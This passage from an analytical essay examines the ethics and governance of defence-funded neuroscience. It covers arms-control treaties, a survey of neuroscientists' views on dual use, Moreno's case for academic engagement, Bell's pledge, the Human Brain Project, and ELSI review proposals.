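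Lowenberg and colleagues use the ordinary polygraph as an example. Most American courts exclude polygraph evidence as unreliable, although 18 states allowed it at the time if both sides agreed. Police still use polygraphs to look for leads, and few people call that misuse, perhaps because the suspect has consented, often after talking to a lawyer. The polygraph is equally unreliable in both settings, but a mistaken lead does less damage than mistaken evidence at a trial. They conclude that misuse depends much more on such circumstances than on whether a technology comes from neuroscience.

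This is a good reason not to review brain research as a single category. It is a weaker reason to reject Moreno's board, because he wanted it to advise on policy, and it could have concentrated on particular uses such as interrogation. Lowenberg and colleagues also concede that a technology that creates feelings of trust or extracts unspoken thoughts may be unusually coercive and invasive. They add that security agencies often classify their work, which keeps it out of public debate and may make misuse more likely. Moreno could use both points to argue that neuroscience deserves special attention, though they apply much better to interrogation than to artificial limbs.

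### What the weapons treaties cover

The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention bans weapons that use living agents or toxins. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers chemicals that kill, injure or temporarily incapacitate people. Together they cover some drugs that act on the brain, but not devices such as magnetic coils or electrodes. Tennison and colleagues acknowledge this gap and note that American dual-use policy has it too.

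In 2016 Moreno wanted the conventions' upcoming reviews to consider magnetic and direct current stimulation. He credited the British scholar Malcolm Dando and his colleagues with leading efforts to bring such issues to the review bodies. Moreno and Nicholas Evans had also started to catalogue other brain technologies that might need regulation.

The existing treaties probably cannot cover stimulation. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical by its "chemical action on life processes", while a coil works through a magnetic field. Governments would probably have to amend the treaty or write a new one. Arms control may also be the wrong tool, because these stimulators have to be on or very near the head, so an army could not use them against enemy troops across a battlefield. The people most at risk would be its own soldiers and prisoners, and rules on consent and torture address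 their situation more directly.

Tennison and colleagues also warn that if some countries accept limits on brain science, other countries or armed groups may exploit those limits to get ahead. Limits on biological weapons carry the same risk, and governments banned those weapons anyway. The risk is a reason to check compliance, which may be harder for brain devices because many of them have legitimate uses in hospitals.

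Tennison and Moreno warn that the Chemical Weapons Convention would ban the use of oxytocin in interrogations, because its definition of a toxic chemical includes any chemical that can cause "temporary incapacitation". They have the definition right, but their conclusion doesn't clearly follow, since a prisoner who feels more trusting is not obviously incapacitated. The convention also allows toxic chemicals for certain purposes, including law enforcement, as long as the types and quantities suit the purpose. A police force could try to rely on that exception, though an army questioning captured soldiers would have a much weaker case. The Third Geneva Convention protects those soldiers more clearly, because it forbids any form of coercion to get information from prisoners of war.

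The law-enforcement exception matters more for aerosols like the gas in the Moscow theatre siege. Moreno calls them "calmatives" and writes that they have attracted the US military's attention. In 2021 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention decided that law enforcement does not justify the aerosolised use of chemicals that act on the central nervous system. The decision closed much of the gap for hostage sieges, but it covers only aerosols and does not settle whether police may inject a suspect with a drug.

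No comparable treaty exists for devices. UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025, but it does not bind governments as a treaty does.

### What neuroscientists thought

Any of these arrangements would need neuroscientists to cooperate, and Moreno had found some of them reluctant even to discuss the subject. Margaret Kosal and Jonathan Huang, whose research Tennison and Moreno cite, surveyed the field more systematically in 2009. They modelled their questions on a 2007 survey of life scientists that the American Association for the Advancement of Science and the National Academy of Sciences had run together. They contacted 1,990 researchers at American academic institutions and received 209 substantive replies.

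Respondents saw more danger in other people's work than in their own. While 57 percent thought their colleagues' research could have dual-use potential, more than a third of that group saw none in their own. Forty-eight percent could imagine a hostile state programme or terrorists misusing a colleague's work, but only 13 percent could imagine this happening with their own. Some of this gap may be self-flattery, but a whole field also contains more research that could be misused than one laboratory does.

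The answers also suggest that the phrase "dual use" confused people. About a third of those who said their work was directly related to military technology saw no dual-use potential in it. They may have been thinking of criminal or terrorist misuse and not counted defence work as harmful.

Of those who answered, 89 percent had not considered security when submitting their own papers, and more than three-quarters rejected a duty to withhold findings that others might misuse. A quarter favoured a national advisory board for cognitive science, which is close to what Moreno had proposed three years earlier, while 28 percent opposed it and 47 percent were undecided. More, about 44 percent, favoured a code of conduct, but only 9 percent wanted an ethics board to monitor publications.

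These figures are a rough guide at best. Only about one in ten of the people contacted gave a substantive reply, and those who already cared about security may have been more likely to reply. If so, the field as a whole was even less concerned than the survey suggests. About half of the respondents who named a department worked in psychology, so engineers who build implants had little influence on the results. The survey is also 17 years old and predates the BRAIN Initiative, a large federal research programme that began in 2013. More than half of the programme's initial funding went to DARPA, so neuroscientists today may be more used to defence money.

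The large undecided group suggests that many respondents had not thought much about oversight. Those who had heard more about research ethics at conferences were more likely to support a code of conduct. The discussions may have persuaded them, but people who already favoured a code may also have been more likely to attend.

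## Defence funding, openness and the duties of researchers

Moreno wants academics to stay involved in defence-funded brain research. He thinks neuroscientists who dislike its military uses would make things worse by refusing the money. He argues that governments will pursue any brain research that promises an advantage, so if universities turn the work down, it will carry on in secret. Secret research receives neither peer review, in which other scientists check a result, nor public criticism.

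He was bluntest in 2006, when he told Burke that barring grants to university scientists would "force government to do it on its own, and secretly". He called for "continued and even increased funding for DARPA" and said that any other approach would be bad for democracy. Six years later, Tennison and Moreno wrote only that separation "may" drive research underground, and called cutting ties "impractical". The later version is easier to defend, but neither supports a bigger budget for DARPA, because universities could stay in contact with the Pentagon with the same funding or less.

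### Whether the research would go ahead anyway

The American government would probably keep trying to enlarge the country's technical superiority. The National Security Council declared it "mandatory" to do so in 1950, and *Security threats versus aggregated truths*, by Tennison, Moreno and Giordano, describes the partnership between the military and universities that followed. Moreno adds that a government committed to superiority will consider even implausible technologies. During the Cold War, officials seriously explored telekinesis and "remote viewing", a supposed psychic ability to see distant places.

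But a government can want a technology and still fail to get it. DARPA has contracted with many neuroscientists at universities and medical schools, as Tennison and colleagues note, presumably because much of the expertise is there. If these scientists refused, the agency would have to find other contractors or build its own laboratories, which would probably be slower and more expensive, and some projects might never succeed. Anyone who thinks most military neuroscience is harmful could count this as a gain, even if the remaining work became more secret. Moreno does not estimate how much of the research would stop rather than move elsewhere.

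Tennison and Moreno quote the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who thinks most rational people would prefer a world without military neuroscience but that some people in the Pentagon find it "too delicious to ignore". They answer that dual use makes such a world unlikely, since armies can draw on civilian discoveries. This is a good reason to doubt that a boycott would be enough, but not much of a reason to accept defence money, because armies can use published civilian research whoever paid for it.

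### What happened to military social science

Moreno cites a precedent from the late 1960s, when many people came to see social and behavioural research for security agencies as politically objectionable, and much of it left American campuses for contract research organisations. He reports that "some argue" the move damaged studies of problems such as communist insurgency, because the agencies got the answers they wanted and the research received too little peer review.

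The episode supports his prediction that research would move elsewhere instead of stopping. It is weaker evidence that the research got worse, since he attributes that judgment to unnamed others and gives no example of a study that went wrong. A contract research organisation is also not necessarily a secret laboratory.

The drug experiments of the 1950s are a more awkward precedent for Moreno, because medical institutions took part in them. The tennis professional who died of a mescaline overdose was a patient at a state psychiatric institute. In his 2004 article, Moreno also mentions government-funded studies at a Montreal hospital that were intended to cause emotional disturbance in women who had just given birth. The researchers had colleagues and professional standards, but these did not protect the subjects. Moreno could reply that the problem was secrecy. If so, a university's involvement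 helps only when the university insists on openness.

### Whether scientists make abuse more respectable

Jonathan Marks, the "neuroskeptic" whom Lowenberg and colleagues criticised, warns of "mutual enchantment" between scientists and security agencies in *A neuroskeptic's guide to neuroethics and national security* (2010). He developed the argument in a chapter of Giordano's essay collection *Neurotechnology in National Security and Defense* (2015), where he cites a 2008 experiment in which Deborah Weisberg and colleagues gave people explanations of psychological phenomena. Non-experts found the explanations more satisfying when they contained irrelevant neuroscience, especially if the explanations were bad. David McCabe and Alan Castel found that readers also considered articles more scientifically credible when they included a brain image, though the effect was small and later researchers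 had trouble reproducing it.

Marks's best evidence concerns the ordinary polygraph. He and a colleague used freedom of information requests to obtain documents on 768 polygraph tests that the US Air Force conducted in Iraq between August 2004 and October 2006. The tests indicated deception in 46 percent of cases and no deception in 47 percent. Only a tenth of the requests for tests contained enough detail for an examiner to ask about a specific act. Two examiners complained that interrogators used a failed test as "a hammer" against detainees, and interrogators regularly did the same to detainees who had passed.

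This is a problem for Moreno, because the scientific criticism of the polygraph was already public. The National Research Council had concluded in 2003 that the method was inherently prone to error. Scientists had identified this weakness through peer review, but interrogators still misused the polygraph.

Marks also describes the two psychologists who designed the harsh interrogation programme that the United States used after the September 2001 attacks. Neither had conducted a real interrogation, and their doctoral research was on high blood pressure and family therapy, but their credentials helped make the programme look scientific. Moreno could use this case too, since independent reviewers might have noticed how little the psychologists knew. Marks wants a wider public debate and does not ask scientists to withdraw. He would support Moreno's neurosecurity board if it had the authority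 to monitor misuse within the government.

Gina Rippon and Carl Senior went further, at least in the title of their 2010 reply to Marks, *Neuroscience has no place in national security*. They resented what they took to be his suggestion that neuroscientists were failing to police themselves. But in passages that Marks quotes, they agreed that neuroscientists should be more aware of the dangers of "overselling our wares", and that brain-imaging researchers should be more vigorous in telling policy makers their concerns.

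These positions are compatible, because a scientist can warn a government about lie detection without taking its money to build a lie detector. Moreno tends to treat funding and contact as much the same, so he does not say why advice from unfunded critics would not be enough.

### Bell's pledge

Curtis Bell, an emeritus scientist at Oregon Health and Science University, proposed a more selective refusal. Darnovsky (2010), in *Socially Responsible Science*, reports that signers of his pledge promise to learn about applications of neuroscience that "violate basic human rights or international law" and to "refuse to knowingly participate" in developing them. Bell's chapter in Giordano's collection concentrates on torture and aggressive war, which he defines as war that is neither in self-defence nor authorised by the UN Security Council. By the time he wrote it, neuroscientists in 17 countries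 had signed, and Uruguay's neuroscience society had included the substance of the pledge in its ethical statement.

Much of this fits Moreno's view. Bell allows signers to work for armed forces and take their money, and does not ask them to leave a field because someone might misuse it. In his 2006 essay for the Center for American Progress, Moreno suggests that society might set limits on the uses of brain research through scientific associations.

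Moreno's warning about secrecy also cannot apply in every case. If neuroscientists refused to help with torture, a government might continue in secret without them, but hardly anyone would conclude that they should take part to keep the research open. Moreno does not say at what point refusing becomes right.

Another part of the pledge is harder to reconcile with Moreno's position. Bell interprets it as barring signers from working for a military engaged in torture or aggressive war, even on something harmless. In his example, a signer would have to turn down a study of how quickly sailors react to emergencies if the navy was fighting an aggressive war. Signers must judge for themselves which wars are aggressive. In 2010, a signer who thought the Iraq war was aggressive would apparently have had to stop all applied work for the Pentagon. If enough people had done so, the result would have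 resembled the separation that Moreno opposes.

One neuroscientist told Bell that it was "kind of creepy" to promise not to do things he had no intention of doing. Bell replies that doctors who mean no harm still take the Hippocratic oath, and that such promises help create a culture of responsibility. He also expects some colleagues to say that elected governments should decide how to use their discoveries, and he answers that democracies violate human rights too.

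He does not show that the pledge has stopped any project. His comparison with the American Psychological Association is more encouraging. Its leaders had accepted psychologists' participation in coercive interrogations. But in 2008, according to Bell, 58 percent of members backed a petition against working where a government held prisoners in violation of international law or the US Constitution. The dispute continued afterwards.

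### The Human Brain Project

Europe tried a form of separation on a large scale with the Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023 with European Union money. The project built computer models of the brain and tools for studying it, and EU rules required it to focus exclusively on civil applications. A big brain research programme can evidently manage without defence funding, so separation in that sense is practical.

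Keeping military users away from the results is much harder. Aicardi, Akintoye and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical and Social Aspects of Neurorobotics*, explain that EU policy allowed research that might meet both civil and military needs if the research itself had a clear civil focus. Some of the project's researchers used models of the brain to control robots, hoping the robots would move more flexibly and understand their surroundings better. They had factories and medical research in mind, but an army could want such a robot too. They also shared their tools through open platforms and open-source software, which a defence contractor could presumably use.

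The project's own ethicists thought the division between civil and military uses was outdated, because political, security and intelligence uses can also do harm. They criticised the EU for defining dual use in terms of goods and technologies when much of the project's research was too early for anyone to know what products might result. According to Aicardi and colleagues, the ethicists responded by involving scientists early in discussions of how people might use their work. This is very close to what Moreno wants, and the project did it without defence money.

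The European experience therefore counts against the claim that cutting financial ties is impractical, but it supports Tennison and Moreno's expectation that civilian research will be useful to armies anyway. It does not show whether a boycott would drive research into secrecy, because the rule covered only EU-funded research and European governments could still pay for military neuroscience elsewhere.

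### Open research and secret uses

Moreno's case for engagement depends on university research being reasonably open. Tennison and Moreno point out that all the material in their 2012 paper was public, and take this as a sign that an open discussion is possible. Moreno goes further in his foreword to Giordano's collection, writing that nearly all science of interest to national security is "either explicit or implicit in the open literature". But a paper based on public sources would contain only public material even if much other work were secret. Moreno acknowledged in 2017 that the Pentagon has classified projects.

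Openness can still make a difference while research is under way. Moreno's 2004 article describes LifeLog, a DARPA plan for a database of everything a person wrote, saw, heard and did. The database might have helped investigators reconstruct a potential terrorist's life, but it could have recorded anyone else's as well. DARPA disclosed the project, civil liberties concerns caused an outcry, and the agency cancelled it. This case supports Moreno's argument better than the history of military social science does, though he discusses it in connection with memory.

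Disclosure helps much less once an agency has a finished technology. A grant record can show who paid for a study of deception, and the published paper can explain the method, but neither reveals whether an interrogator later used it on a prisoner. Lowenberg and colleagues expect security agencies to classify many such uses. In the Iraq polygraph case, Marks and his colleague had to request the documents to learn how interrogators had behaved. University involvement probably makes the research more open, but the public needs another way to find out what agencies do with the results.

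### What Moreno asks of researchers

Moreno asks fairly little of individual neuroscientists. In the 2006 essay, he wanted neuroscience programmes to teach science policy, including how funding sources affect the direction of research and which uses of that research are acceptable. In 2012, Tennison and Moreno suggested that scientists learn about the possible uses of their work and help write the rules for their dealings with security agencies. They extended this suggestion to scientists who had never taken defence money, which makes sense if the military relies heavily on civilian discoveries. But they wrote only that scientists "could" do these things, and did not say that anyone who declined would be at fault.

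They compare neuroscientists with the nuclear scientists who opposed atomic weapons, and they credit those scientists with helping to bring about the test-ban treaties of the 1960s and the missile reductions of the 1980s. Bell recalls an earlier and less successful effort, in which 155 atomic scientists petitioned the American government in 1945 to consider demonstrating the bomb on a remote island instead of using it on cities. The petition came too late, and the government ignored it.

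Neuroscientists can start earlier than nuclear scientists did, because most of the devices that worry Moreno are still experimental. But their task may be harder in other ways, because they would have to argue about many smaller technologies, several of which also help patients, while nuclear scientists could campaign against one kind of weapon that everyone recognised as terrible.

Moreno is harsher about neuroethicists. In 2017 he accused them of "scholarly malpractice" for leaving military neurotechnology mainly to political scientists and technology journalists. The charge is reasonable against a whole field that neglects a main source of funding for the research it studies, but it is too strong against individuals, because someone who works on consent in dementia has no special duty to write about DARPA.

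### Ethics panels and ELSI review

Moreno had made two more concrete proposals in 2004. The first was a funded programme of research on the ethics of national security neuroscience, similar to the one in genetics. He thought scholars could debate the main issues in public even if the technical details stayed secret. The second was an advisory panel on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) within agencies such as DARPA. Its members would have security clearances but would not be federal employees.

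Gary Marchant and Lyn Gaudet, in another chapter of Giordano's collection, explain why such a panel is hard to design. Reviewers inside the military can see classified work but may not feel free to ask hard questions. Civilian reviewers are more independent, but even with clearances they would almost certainly have less access to information and key staff. Moreno's panel is a compromise between the two. Members who found something alarming in classified files could not tell the public, a further drawback that Moreno does not discuss. The panel might restore some of the expert criticism that secrecy prevents, but it would do little for public accountability.

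Marchant and Gaudet suggest adapting the environmental impact statement, which American agencies must prepare before major projects that could significantly affect the environment. Under a similar rule, a defence agency would have to study what might happen if a technology spread to civilians, and whether an alternative would do less damage. The agency could still go ahead with its original plan, but it would need staff who understood the risks, and outsiders could challenge the published study.

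In 2014 a DARPA-sponsored report by a National Research Council committee that included Moreno recommended a fuller procedure. Tennison and colleagues list its five steps. An agency would first screen research proposals for ethical, legal and social problems, then look more closely at any that raised concerns. It would monitor the projects it funded and correct them where necessary. It would also consult the public and periodically review its own procedure. Monitoring is important because initial screening can miss a lot. For example, a brain stimulator for depression might raise few concerns until someone proposed using it on tired pilots.

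In 2013, when DARPA announced a programme to treat psychiatric illness with brain implants, it said that it had convened an ELSI panel similar to the one Moreno had suggested. It is unclear whether that panel still meets, or whether any agency has adopted all five steps of the 2014 procedure. The National Research Council, which recommended the procedure, cannot require agencies to follow it.
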